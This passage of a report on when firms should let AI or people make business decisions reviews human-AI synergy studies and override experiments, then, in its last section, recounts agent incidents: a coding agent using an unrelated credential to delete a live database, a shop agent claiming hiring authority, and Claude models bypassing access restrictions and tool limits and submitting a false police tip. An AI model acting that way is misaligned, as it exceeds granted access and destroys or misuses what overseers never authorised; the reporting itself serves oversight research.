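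A rough calculation can estimate how often people chose correctly when their own answer differed from the AI's. It assumes that each task has two possible answers, that the person's errors are independent of the AI's, and that people keep any answer on which both agree. In the hotel task, the person and the AI would disagree about 48% of the reviews. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have chosen correctly in about 60% of those disagreements. If they had always sided with the AI, they would have been right in 69% of the disagreements. In the bird task, the two would disagree about 36% of the photographs, and people must have chosen correctly in about 86% of those cases, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer.

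Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. It probably also matters that the person makes the final decision. Someone who is better than the AI can ignore it and lose nothing, but someone who is worse has to give up her own judgment to perform as well as the AI, which people often find hard. The finding on relative skill may therefore depend on the person making the final decision.

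### Newer models, a similar result

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative, and many were simple statistical models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, on an almost entirely different set of studies. AI agents search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers, and the analysis updates automatically as new studies appear. The run of October 26, 2026 covered 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons.

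The main result held. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Without eight unusual experiments, the second figure shrinks to −0.20 but is still clearly negative.

That second figure also rests on far less evidence. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone. The others can show that AI helps a firm's staff, but not whether it would do as well without them.

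Two findings changed. In 2024, explanations from the AI made no measurable difference, but in the new studies, people gained more from AI that explained its answers. Generative AI working alone now does about as well as people alone in creation tasks, and clearly better in decision tasks. By the logic of the hotel reviews, giving a person the last word should increasingly hurt results in decision tasks of this kind.

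Relative skill still mattered, but this time Vaccaro and colleagues report its effect on augmentation. People gained much more when the AI was better than they were. This is almost bound to happen, since good advice helps more than bad advice. A firm can't tell from this result whether to keep the reviewer.

Vaccaro and colleagues treat all such comparisons between kinds of experiment as exploratory, because tasks, people and ways of working overlap across studies. They checked the agents' work on small samples. A second agent, from a different developer, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions it checked and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers.

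### Dividing the work

A firm can give the person and the AI different parts of the work, instead of having the person check a complete decision. In the new analysis, experiments that did this showed more augmentation and more synergy. In 2024, only three experiments had divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance.

Those three experiments divided the work between people and AI in different ways. In one, physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of a patient and gave feedback on particular features before the AI made its assessment. The AI was right 93% of the time with their feedback and 87% without it, while the therapists alone were right 75% of the time. In another, an AI classified the images it expected to classify better than a person would and passed the rest to a person. Together they scored 84%, compared with 75% for the AI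 alone and 67% for the person alone. In the third, people edited AI-drafted summaries, and the results were slightly worse than the summaries people wrote from scratch. Dividing the work helps only if each partner gets the part it does better, and for people that part may not be editing a mediocre draft.

The therapists also show that a partner who is less accurate overall can still contribute, since they had information about their patients that the AI lacked. The grocery buyer who knows that the school is closed is in the same position, and she might do more good by telling the agent about the closure than by changing its order.

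A firm can also have a person and an AI work on the same problem separately and then combine their answers. Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human-AI Ensembles* that this can work even when neither is clearly better or the AI is worse, provided they make different errors. Suppose a manager's forecasts of a new shop's sales have a typical error of 20%, and an AI's have one of 25%. If neither is biased and their errors are unrelated, the average of the two forecasts has a typical error of √(20² + 25²)/2, or about 16%, lower than either alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is off by about 21%, and the firm would do better to use the manager's forecast alone. To keep the errors different, the manager has to make her forecast before she sees the AI's, unlike a reviewer, who sees the AI's answer first.

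### When the agent decides whom to involve

In the image experiment, the AI chose which cases to pass to a person. An agent can make that choice at every step, and *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents make it in a shared maze. The agent and a person each controlled one figure, only one figure could move per turn, and the game ended when either reached the exit. On each turn, the agent could move its own figure, ask the person to move and recommend a direction, or leave the move entirely to the person. In some games the agent started two steps closer to the exit, in some the person did, and in the others neither had this advantage.

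Each of four models first tried 50 mazes alone. GPT-5.6 Sol and Command A+ completed all of them, Qwen 3.8 27B completed 98%, and the older Command R completed 22%. The table shows how often each then involved the person on the first move.

| Model | Agent closer | Equal | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
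| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three strong models involved the person mostly when the person was better placed. Command R often asked for help, but with little regard for who was closer. Frequent requests for help are not a reliable sign that an agent is safe, because a weak agent may ask at the wrong times. None of the models ever left the first move entirely to the person, so they tried to steer even when they involved someone.

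The experiment was small, and four of the researchers played all the human parts. It also made the choice unusually easy, because the agent could work out from the map who was closer. An agent that orders yoghurt has no comparable way to work out what the buyer knows. Even with the map, the strong models moved their own figure first in about a fifth of the games in which the person was closer.

### Learning when to trust the AI

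People may be poor at judging when to trust an AI because most experiments never show them whether their trust was justified. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only ten of the papers included feedback on whether an answer was right.

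The average g for synergy was −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its answers, the gap was wider, with g at −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and feedback presumably lets people learn which explanations to believe. None of the studies gave feedback to only some of its participants, so these comparisons are between studies that may also have differed in other ways.

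If the explanation is right, the structure of a decision matters indirectly, through the feedback reviewers get. A buyer who approves milk orders soon sees whether the agent or her own correction was more accurate, while someone who approves a hiring shortlist gets much poorer feedback. Berger and colleagues warn that late or noisy feedback obstructs learning. Reviewers may therefore stay bad at correcting an agent in the less structured decisions that firms most want them to review.

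### Decisions without an answer key

The tasks studied greatly limit what all these results can show. Vaccaro and colleagues define a "decision task" as choosing from a set of options or giving a number, and the typical experiment scores the choice against a known answer. Organization theory would call these well-structured decisions, however hard they may be. Creation tasks are more open, but writing a summary isn't the same as deciding whether to enter a new country. Comparing the two types of task therefore doesn't test whether people add more to ill-structured decisions.

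Researchers often expect the need for human oversight to vary with the type of decision. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), for example, sorts decisions into strategic, tactical and operational ones. The expected difference in oversight between these types is a premise of its experiment, not a result.

*Beyond Black Boxes*, a study in the journal *Strategy Science*, comes closer to an ill-structured business decision. In December 2024, 976 managers in the United States and Britain had to plan a profitable technology start-up that would cut restaurants' food waste by half within five years. They watched a short video about a method for developing strategies, wrote a plan of at least 250 words, estimated its chance of success and then revised the plan. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, to chat with GPT-4o or to use an agentic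 system built from the same model. In that system, one agent read each request and passed it either to an agent that drafted strategies or to one that gave guidance.

Two experts rated every plan from one to five before and after revision, without knowing which managers had AI help. The table shows how much more each AI group's plans improved than those of the managers who revised alone. Differences in parentheses are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

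| Change compared with revising alone | GPT-4o chat | Agentic system |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, all managers | +0.26 | (−0.03) |
| Quality, at least ten years of managerial experience | (+0.20) | +0.42 |
| Quality, managers with PhDs | (+0.55) | (+0.16) |
| Own estimate of success, all managers | (+1.7 points) | +3.3 points |
| Own estimate of success, managers with PhDs | +4.7 points | +8.4 points |

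The ordinary chatbot slightly improved managers' plans. The agentic system made managers more optimistic without improving their plans on average, and this pattern was strongest among those with PhDs. Many of them gave the agentic system the task and did not follow up: 64% asked it only one question, compared with 34% of the PhDs who used the chatbot. Experienced managers improved their plans with the agentic system, and they more often used it to evaluate and refine their own ideas. This fits the finding that people who are good at a task get more out of AI, but the evidence is weak because the group had only 184 members and the researchers compared many groups and outcomes.

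GPT-4o is old by now, and the researchers tested a system with only three of its ten planned agents. A more lasting limitation is that nobody measured the AI alone. The study shows augmentation for some managers but leaves open whether GPT-4o would have written better plans by itself. The researchers could easily have tested this by having it write a few hundred plans and mixing them with the others that the experts rated.

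The plans were also hard to rate. Two newer AI models that scored the same plans for quality barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The experiment also fixed the goal, so the managers had to find a way to halve food waste but didn't have to decide whether halving it was worth the cost. The grocery chain's finance department and shop managers can't agree on that question.

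### Whether human strategy is safer

Okeke and Abel (2026) argue in *Is Strategic Decision-Making Still Human?* that keeping strategic decisions with people is not automatically safer, though a cautious firm might do so for lack of good evidence. They cite research showing that even experienced executives have systematic biases and reason toward the conclusions they want. For example, a director who has spent two years promoting a move into a neighboring country is probably not the best judge of whether to go ahead. Okeke and Abel add that an AI can shape a decision by filtering the options before people discuss them, so executives can keep the final vote and still lose much of their control.

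The objection is a fair reason not to presume that people choose better, but it doesn't show that an AI would. AI systems also have leanings. In Park's business dilemmas, two models gave the same kind of answer every time when the wording was neutral. If many firms relied on one such model, they could all make the same mistake, whereas executives' biases tend to differ.

A fair comparison between AI and people must use results that neither could have known. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) point out in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* that an AI and venture capitalists can give start-ups the same ratings and both be wrong. They therefore had AI models and people predict which real new ventures would succeed before anyone knew the outcomes. According to NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?*, the best models did significantly better than experienced people.

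This is strong evidence against the idea that only humans can exercise strategic judgment, since predicting success is a large part, though not all, of choosing an investment. The forecasts had a clear test that lay in the future, so the task involved a great deal of uncertainty but no goal ambiguity.

AI can also be good at one part of a strategic job and bad at another. In an experiment at the University of Cambridge, 344 students and bank managers ran a virtual car company, and GPT-4o played the same game. heise online's *AI as boss* reports that the AI did better than the people on key figures but handled market shocks badly. Newer models may handle them better. But a firm that had tested GPT-4o only in calm years would have missed this weakness and wrongly concluded that it didn't need a person.

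### Relative skill predicts better than task type

Where researchers have measured both relative skill and task type, relative skill is clearly the better predictor of whether a person adds anything. In the 2024 analysis, the average g differed by 1.00 between tasks where the person was better than the AI and tasks where the AI was better, but by only 0.46 between creation and decision tasks. The F statistic, which compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, was 82 for relative skill and 8 for task type.

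Results also varied widely within decision tasks. g was −0.81 when the answer was a number, −0.53 when it was one of two options, and +0.11 when people chose among several categories. All three are well-structured decisions, yet the spread in g across them is larger than the difference between decision tasks and creation tasks.

Part of the apparent effect of task type may be due to the relative skill of the person and the AI. In the creation tasks of the 2024 analysis, the pair beat the AI alone by 1.07 and the person alone by 0.52, which suggests that the AI was usually less skilled than the person. In decision tasks it was usually more skilled. Vaccaro and colleagues offer another explanation, that creative work contains routine parts which people can leave to the AI. Both explanations could be true, and no experiment has varied the type of task while keeping relative skill constant.

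To use this finding, a firm has to know whether the person or the agent decides better, which is much easier to test for some decisions than for others. The grocery chain could have the agent, the buyer, and the buyer with the agent's help each redo 200 past milk orders. Because it knows how much milk the shops sold, it would have an answer within a week. For the choice of a regional supplier, it has perhaps three past cases to test on, and its directors still disagree about which went well. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, not where the reasoning is deepest.

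## Field experiments on managers who override algorithms

A few companies have measured whether managers' overrides of an algorithm make or lose money by randomly allowing some overrides and blocking others. The difference in profit between the two groups is the value of the managers' review, before subtracting the cost of their time.

Each study covers one recurring decision, such as how much to discount a dress, so it can show whether the value of oversight varies within a single type of decision. Nearly all tested prediction systems built before today's AI agents, and some of the data go back to 2010.

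### New car parts and old ones

A US car parts retailer used an algorithm to flag products that sold too poorly in a particular store to justify their shelf space. Its buyers overrode more than half of these recommendations and kept the products. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested whether the buyers were right. The retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others.

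The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for growth-stage products, which were new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining ones. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that the 12-month trial covered more than 30,000 products and that the gain on new products was over 23%. The overall result was negative because the vast majority of car parts are mature or declining.

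The algorithm predicted demand from product histories, local car registrations and the weather, but a new product has no history. Buyers could also draw on what they heard from manufacturers, whom they talked to all the time. While a car is under warranty, dealers handle its replacement parts and buy them directly from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers know early on which parts are selling. For a brake pad that has been on sale for ten years, the sales record probably contains most of what a manufacturer could add, and a buyer's hunch is more likely to make the decision worse.

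This fits the idea that people should keep the less structured decisions, since cause and effect are harder to judge for a new product. But uncertainty was only part of the reason, because the buyers' contacts at the manufacturers also gave them information that the algorithm lacked. Without it, the buyers would have been guessing too. The goal was the same for new and old parts, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of goal ambiguity.

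### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

A later experiment had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) report in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that when a spare-parts chain let its merchants change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, profitability was 4.92% higher than with full automation.

One possible reason is that this arrangement uses what people know and leaves the calculation to the algorithm. A merchant who hears that a part is selling well can raise its forecast without working out how many each store should stock. The physical therapists helped in a similar way when they gave feedback on an AI's analysis before it made its assessment. But the first experiment covered only products that an algorithm had recommended removing, so the two results may also differ for other reasons.

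In their *Web Appendix*, Kesavan and colleagues work out when adjustments make a forecast more accurate. If the algorithm's error is ε and the merchant's adjustment is η, the variance of the adjusted forecast's error is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

Adjustments add noise, so they reduce the variance only if the covariance between the errors and the adjustments is below −½var(η). Suppose the grocery chain's forecasts of milk sales are typically off by 20 cartons, and the buyer's adjustments are typically 10 cartons. The correlation between the errors and the adjustments must then be below −0.25. If it is −0.1, the buyer knows something, but her adjustments still make the forecast worse. The spare-parts merchants easily met this condition. Their var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so their adjustments reduced the variance by 1,768.

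Adjustments again helped most with new products. They cut forecast errors sharply for growth-stage products and hardly at all for established ones. They also earned more on products from large suppliers, without making those forecasts significantly more accurate. A firm that tests its reviewers on accuracy alone may therefore misjudge their value.

The fifth of products with the highest gross margin also accounted for 97% of the net gain from adjustments, while adjustments lost a little money in three of the five lowest-margin groups. Adjustments made forecasts more accurate for high-margin products but not for low-margin ones. Merchants may think harder about products that matter more. If so, higher stakes make oversight more valuable both because there is more to lose and because the reviewer takes more care.

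### Two experiments at Zalando

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, lets an algorithm set the discounts on most of its products each week, separately for each country. Category managers, who specialize in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it. During the period studied, their overrides covered about 7% of prices and 15% of revenue. Managers could only lower a price, and they always chose the same discount for every country.

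It was hard to predict whether these overrides would help. Managers follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it appears in the data. But a single discount for all countries ignores differences in demand between them. Interviews also confirmed that some managers distrusted the algorithm because they could not see how it worked.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that blocked a random selection of overrides. The first included only the half of overrides that Zalando predicted would do worst, to limit the risk. It covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. The second covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked all overrides in the treatment group, whatever their predicted quality.

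The table shows how blocking changed revenue and profit on the products that managers had tried to discount. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| Overrides blocked | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: predicted worse half | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | −38% | (−13%) |
| Second experiment: predicted worse half | −21% | (+11%) |
| Second experiment: predicted better half | −51% | −32% |

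Blocking the overrides kept prices higher, so Zalando sold much less, but in the first experiment it still made far more profit. The 237% figure is so high partly because some of these products lost money at the managers' prices, which made the total profit used for comparison small.

In the second experiment, blocking all overrides cut revenue on these products but did not significantly change profit. Neither changed significantly across the whole assortment, most of which managers had not touched. But the overrides varied widely in quality, and blocking the better half cut profit by 32%.

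The results for the worse half differ widely between the experiments, even though Zalando selected it by the same measure both times. The gain from blocking bad overrides evidently depends on when and where a firm does it. Two weeks may also be too short to measure the full effect, because managers sometimes discount clothes to clear excess stock, and the cost of leaving those clothes unsold may not appear until the end of the season.

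### Predicting which overrides will help

Zalando predicted the quality of overrides with tools it already had. Its software forecasts how many units of a product will sell in each country at 15 levels of discount. The company compared the profit margins it expected at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, and ranked the overrides by the difference.

The grocery chain could make a similar calculation. Suppose a cheese costs €6, the algorithm would charge €9 and a buyer wants to charge €7. If the chain expects to sell 100 at €9 and 180 at €7, the override would cut expected profit from €300 to €180, and the chain should probably block it. If a wine has the same cost and prices but the chain expects to sell 20 bottles at €9 and 80 at €7, the override would raise expected profit from €60 to €80.

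An algorithm that maximizes profit should not normally forecast a higher profit from a manager's price than from its own. But Zalando's algorithm must stay within safety limits, including a maximum weekly price change, because its forecasts can be wrong. Managers can exceed those limits, and Huelden and colleagues believe this explains the profitable overrides, in which an expert sees a reason for an unusually large discount and the forecast supports it.

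This method cannot identify good overrides that are based on information missing from the forecast. When a car-parts buyer learns from a manufacturer that a new part is selling well, the algorithm may classify her best override as a mistake. A firm that filters overrides this way should probably exempt new products, or at least let managers explain what they know.

Zalando's results are a problem for any rule that assigns oversight by type of decision. All of its discounts are the same type, because they recur every week, the company measures the results, and the goal is the same. A rule based on type could therefore only allow all the overrides or block them all. According to a rough calculation from the published estimates, blocking them all would reduce profit on the affected products by about 13%, while blocking only the worse half would raise it by about 5%. The 5% is too uncertain to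 rely on, but sorting individual overrides clearly did better than blocking them all.

Firms without such forecasts can use simpler signals, such as the direction and size of an adjustment. *Forecast value added in demand planning* combines about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. People's adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones usually improved it, particularly when large. A firm could start by asking its buyers to justify every upward adjustment.

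Managers might also change their behavior once they know that a firm is filtering their overrides. Zalando's managers did not know about the test in the first experiment. If they had known, they might have stopped looking for errors or learned to propose only the discounts that the filter accepts.

### A reviewer with the wrong goal

Reviewers can misunderstand what their company wants, just as an agent can. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studies clearance sales at the fashion chain Zara, where one manager per country decides every week how far to mark down prices. In a 2008 pilot, software that recommended prices had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' incentive pay depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations. In the winter 2010 sales, managers accepted 61% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores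 and only 46% in franchise countries.

In many overrides, managers followed an older rule of thumb and cut the price if the stock would not sell out before the end of the sale. The software was designed to maximize revenue, even if that left some clothes unsold. Its median recommendation was no further markdown, while the managers' median was 20%. The longer a product's stock would take to run out, the more likely managers were to override the software.

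Zara had a clear goal and paid its managers to pursue it, but they continued to watch a different measure. They would therefore have adjusted even a perfect recommendation toward the wrong goal. Showing managers a revenue score did not change their behavior at first. A year later Zara added each manager's own score from the previous year, and acceptance of the recommendations in franchise countries rose by about nine percentage points compared with the other countries. The score probably meant little to managers until they had something to compare it with.

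Zara did not assign these changes at random, and the study does not calculate what each override cost. But the findings suggest that a firm whose reviewers often disagree with an agent could start with an easy check of whether both are using the same measure of success.

### Hiring and bail

In hiring, a firm often can't tell whether a manager who ignores a test knows more than the test or just wants something else. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, model a manager who values each applicant at

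(1 − k)a + kb,

where a is the applicant's value to the firm, b is anything else that attracts the manager, including a false impression, and k is the weight the manager gives it. Managers make more exceptions to the test if they have better private information, but also if k is higher. The number of exceptions therefore cannot show which kind of manager a firm has. It has to look at how the hires turn out.

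Hoffman and colleagues studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-center work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers were free to ignore it. New workers stayed about 25% longer after the firms introduced the test, which mattered because half of those who left did so within 99 days. But managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with stays 6% to 7% shorter for a one-standard-deviation increase in a manager's exception rate.

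Some rejected applicants were hired later, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare them with the people hired first. Green and yellow applicants who had been passed over for a red applicant stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicant did. Managers might have accepted shorter stays to get faster workers, but the researchers found no sign of this in the firms that recorded output per hour.

This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized experiment. The researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because a green applicant turned the job down. They also warn that managers' impressions may be more valuable in skilled jobs with complex tasks, such as running a grocery shop.

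Bail involves a deeper disagreement about goals. A judge decides whether a defendant may go home before trial, and people differ over how many defendants to lock up to prevent one crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoid this dispute by comparing each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. For a judge who releases 75%, they estimate how many people would have missed a court date or been arrested again if the court had instead released the 75% with the lowest risk scores.

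Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court in this large US city assigned cases to judges almost at random, so Angelova and colleagues could estimate this from the records of more lenient judges. The algorithm was a simple points system that the city used from 2016 to early 2020.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random. The 10% who beat the algorithm had about as many years of experience as the rest and overrode it about as often, so a court could not have identified them by seniority or number of overrides.

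In a survey, the better judges put more weight on information that the algorithm lacked about defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offense while on release. Both groups had private information, but only the better judges used it well. The value of oversight therefore depends on who provides it, even when the decision, the law and the algorithm are the same.

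Putting more pressure on reviewers may not make them more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before they faced reelection, but misconduct hardly changed. A manager who expects blame for an agent's mistakes may likewise become more cautious without getting better at spotting them.

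Reviewers can also be inconsistent. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, built a model of each salesperson at an aluminum retailer from that person's past prices. In a field experiment, giving salespeople their own models' recommendations increased profits. Since the models had learned only from those past prices, the gain presumably came from salespeople applying their own pricing habits more consistently.

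### Field experiments with language models

Companies now run similar trials with language models. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomized experiments in which an online retailer added generative AI to seven parts of its business in 2023 and 2024, including customer service and advertising. The effect on sales ranged from no detectable change to a 16.3% increase, depending on how much the AI added to what the firm was already doing. The experiments did not measure the effect of letting a person override the AI.

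Other experiments test agents more directly. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) provides randomized field evidence on a sales agent trained on commercial conversations, and *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment in Alibaba's customer service. These experiments extend the method from prices and stock to conversations. A single override is harder to judge in a conversation because a person who steps in affects what the customer says afterwards, but firms can still count results such as purchases and complaints.

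Language models may reduce the value of some overrides that used to help. An agent that could read a buyer's emails and call notes would learn some of what the car-parts manufacturers told her, but not what she heard in unrecorded conversations. Zalando's method of predicting good overrides may also be harder to apply, because it needs a forecast of what would happen with and without the override. An agent that recommends a supplier in a paragraph of text may not provide that forecast, so the firm would have to produce it separately.

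### Decisions that nobody can score

All of these studies had a measurable outcome, such as profit, revenue, months in a job or missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues note that their method suits bail because the law allows judges only one aim, to prevent misconduct before trial. In criminal sentencing and college admissions, decision makers may pursue several aims. Someone who overrides an algorithm in these settings may have predicted badly, or may have been pursuing a legitimate aim that the algorithm left out.

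The method also needs many similar decisions, and a company willing to let some of them go wrong. Zalando could block thousands of discounts for two weeks, but no firm enters enough new countries to test ignoring its directors' objections in a random half of them. Decisions whose success nobody can measure, which are the ones managers are most reluctant to delegate, are therefore almost absent from this evidence.

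Even when a decision's results are measured well, unclear goals can make them hard to judge. In Zalando's first experiment, blocking overrides cut revenue by 60% and more than tripled profit. A company that wanted to win customers quickly might have called those overrides a success, while one that needed cash would have called them a failure. Zalando could judge them because it had already set its algorithm to maximize profit while meeting a revenue target.

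## What happens when agents decide in real organizations

Researchers choose beforehand which decision an experiment will test, but a company has less control over which decisions its agent makes. An agent that meets an obstacle may make a decision that nobody meant to delegate. The best evidence on such decisions comes from incidents and trials in real organizations, though it is messy.

### A routine task that ended in a deleted database

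PocketOS runs a software platform for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jeremy Crane, had an AI coding agent working on a routine task in a test environment, a copy of the system where mistakes should do no harm. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) recounts what happened, based on Crane's public post and an interview with him.

The agent found that its login details did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a credential that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. That credential gave full access to the hosting provider's system, and the volume had the same name in the test and live environments. The agent deleted the live database and its backup. The whole episode took nine seconds, and PocketOS's customers lost their reservation records.

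This task was clear, ordinary and seemingly low-stakes, so a rule that routine decisions are safe to delegate would have allowed it. But the rule applies to the task as a whole, and the damage came from a decision the agent made while carrying it out. Although that decision was also well-structured, it was irreversible, and a rule based only on structure does not take reversibility into account.

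The login problem was arguably an exception in Perrow's sense. Dealing with it was then no longer routine, so it doesn't count against the rule. But the rule only helps if the agent recognizes an exception and stops.

Many office tasks also mix several kinds of decision. Aquino quotes James Cook, a senior partner at IBM, on an employee who asks an agent about parental leave. The agent may explain the policy, calculate what the employee is entitled to, suggest a plan and file the request. A firm that classified the whole exchange as "answering a question" would miss that filing the request is an action.

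A human reviewer might not have saved the database. Nobody can watch and interrupt in nine seconds. A request for approval would have given Crane time, but if it had shown only the volume's name, which was the same in both environments, he could easily have approved it. A credential that worked only in the test environment would have prevented the deletion whether or not anyone was paying attention. This agrees with UnderSpecBench, where the reach of the agents' tools mattered more than how dangerous the instruction sounded.

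Crane says he had configured explicit safety rules, so he had stated at least some limits. The agent apparently lacked the information that the volume was live. It also used a credential that nobody had given it for this purpose, and more information about the volume would not have corrected that. All of this comes from Crane, a founder who had some reason to stress his suppliers' faults over his own.

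### An agent with a whole shop to run

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent had a much vaguer job with much less at stake. For about a month in 2025, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and used the company's chat system to deal with customers, who were Anthropic employees. It was told to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. People from a partner company, Andon Labs, filled the fridge.

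The shop lost money for several reasons. For a while, Claudius told customers to pay into an account it made up, which was plainly a lack of ability. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost because it quoted prices without looking anything up. When an employee offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. An unclear goal doesn't explain these mistakes, since every reading of "make a profit" favors selling a $15 product for $100.

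Employees also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes and even free goods, including a tungsten cube. This case is harder because a real shopkeeper may well give up some profit to keep customers happy, and the instructions did not specify how much goodwill was worth. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too ready to agree. If so, the agent filled a gap in its instructions with priorities from its training, as the models did in Park's business dilemmas.

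But a clearer goal would probably not have been enough. One employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when almost all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The second phase, which Anthropic reported in December of that year in *Project Vend* (2025), went much better. The business rarely had a losing week, and it opened in New York and London. The agent ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, but Anthropic had also changed how the shop worked. The stock system now always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could collect payment before ordering. When someone asked for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time before answering, which made prices higher and waits longer, but both were more realistic.

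Anthropic counts these procedures among its most effective changes. In Simon's terms, they turned a nonprogrammed decision into a programmed one. The goal was still profit and was no clearer than before, so the firm gained by giving the decision more structure.

Adding a supervisor worked less well. Anthropic appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up an item's whole price instead of part of it. Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of a customer for every one it denied. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model, so they tended to miss the same things.

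People caught some of what the agents missed. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, until another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. After a vote on what to call the chief executive, Claudius announced that an employee had won the job itself, and the people running the project had to take back control.

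Claudius made most of these proposals in a chat channel full of curious colleagues, some of whom tried to trick it while others corrected it. Few firms have that many volunteers to review an agent's proposals. Anthropic also kept one firm control by never giving Claudius a way to pay for purchases, so the agent had to check with a person first.

*Project Vend* can't show how much each fix contributed, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the set of agents over the same months. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. Today's models are much more capable than Sonnet 4.5, so some of these errors may have disappeared without any change in procedure.

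### Unintended actions on real websites

The agents at PocketOS and in the shop had unusual freedom, but similar failures occur in ordinary tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior by Claude models. The models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

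Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) describes one case in more detail. Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about one of them. The site's records list the tip as spam. Nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October.

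This instruction specified almost nothing, since the agent had to choose its own goal on a page that nobody had picked. The form was clear, and a reviewer who checked only how well the agent filled in the fields would have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic thinks it could have avoided some of the failures if the test tasks had stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network, according to a Korean summary of the findings, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). This is real-world support for the finding that incomplete instructions cause errors.

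Most of the cases also have another cause, which Anthropic calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The PocketOS agent behaved in much the same way. Such an agent is already working around one limit, so adding more limits to the instruction may just give it more to work around. According to the Korean summary, vague tasks come up every day in real use, which is why Anthropic also relies on training and automatic filters.

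Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic's immediate response was to disconnect its internal tests from the web. This measure did not depend on instructions or reviewers.

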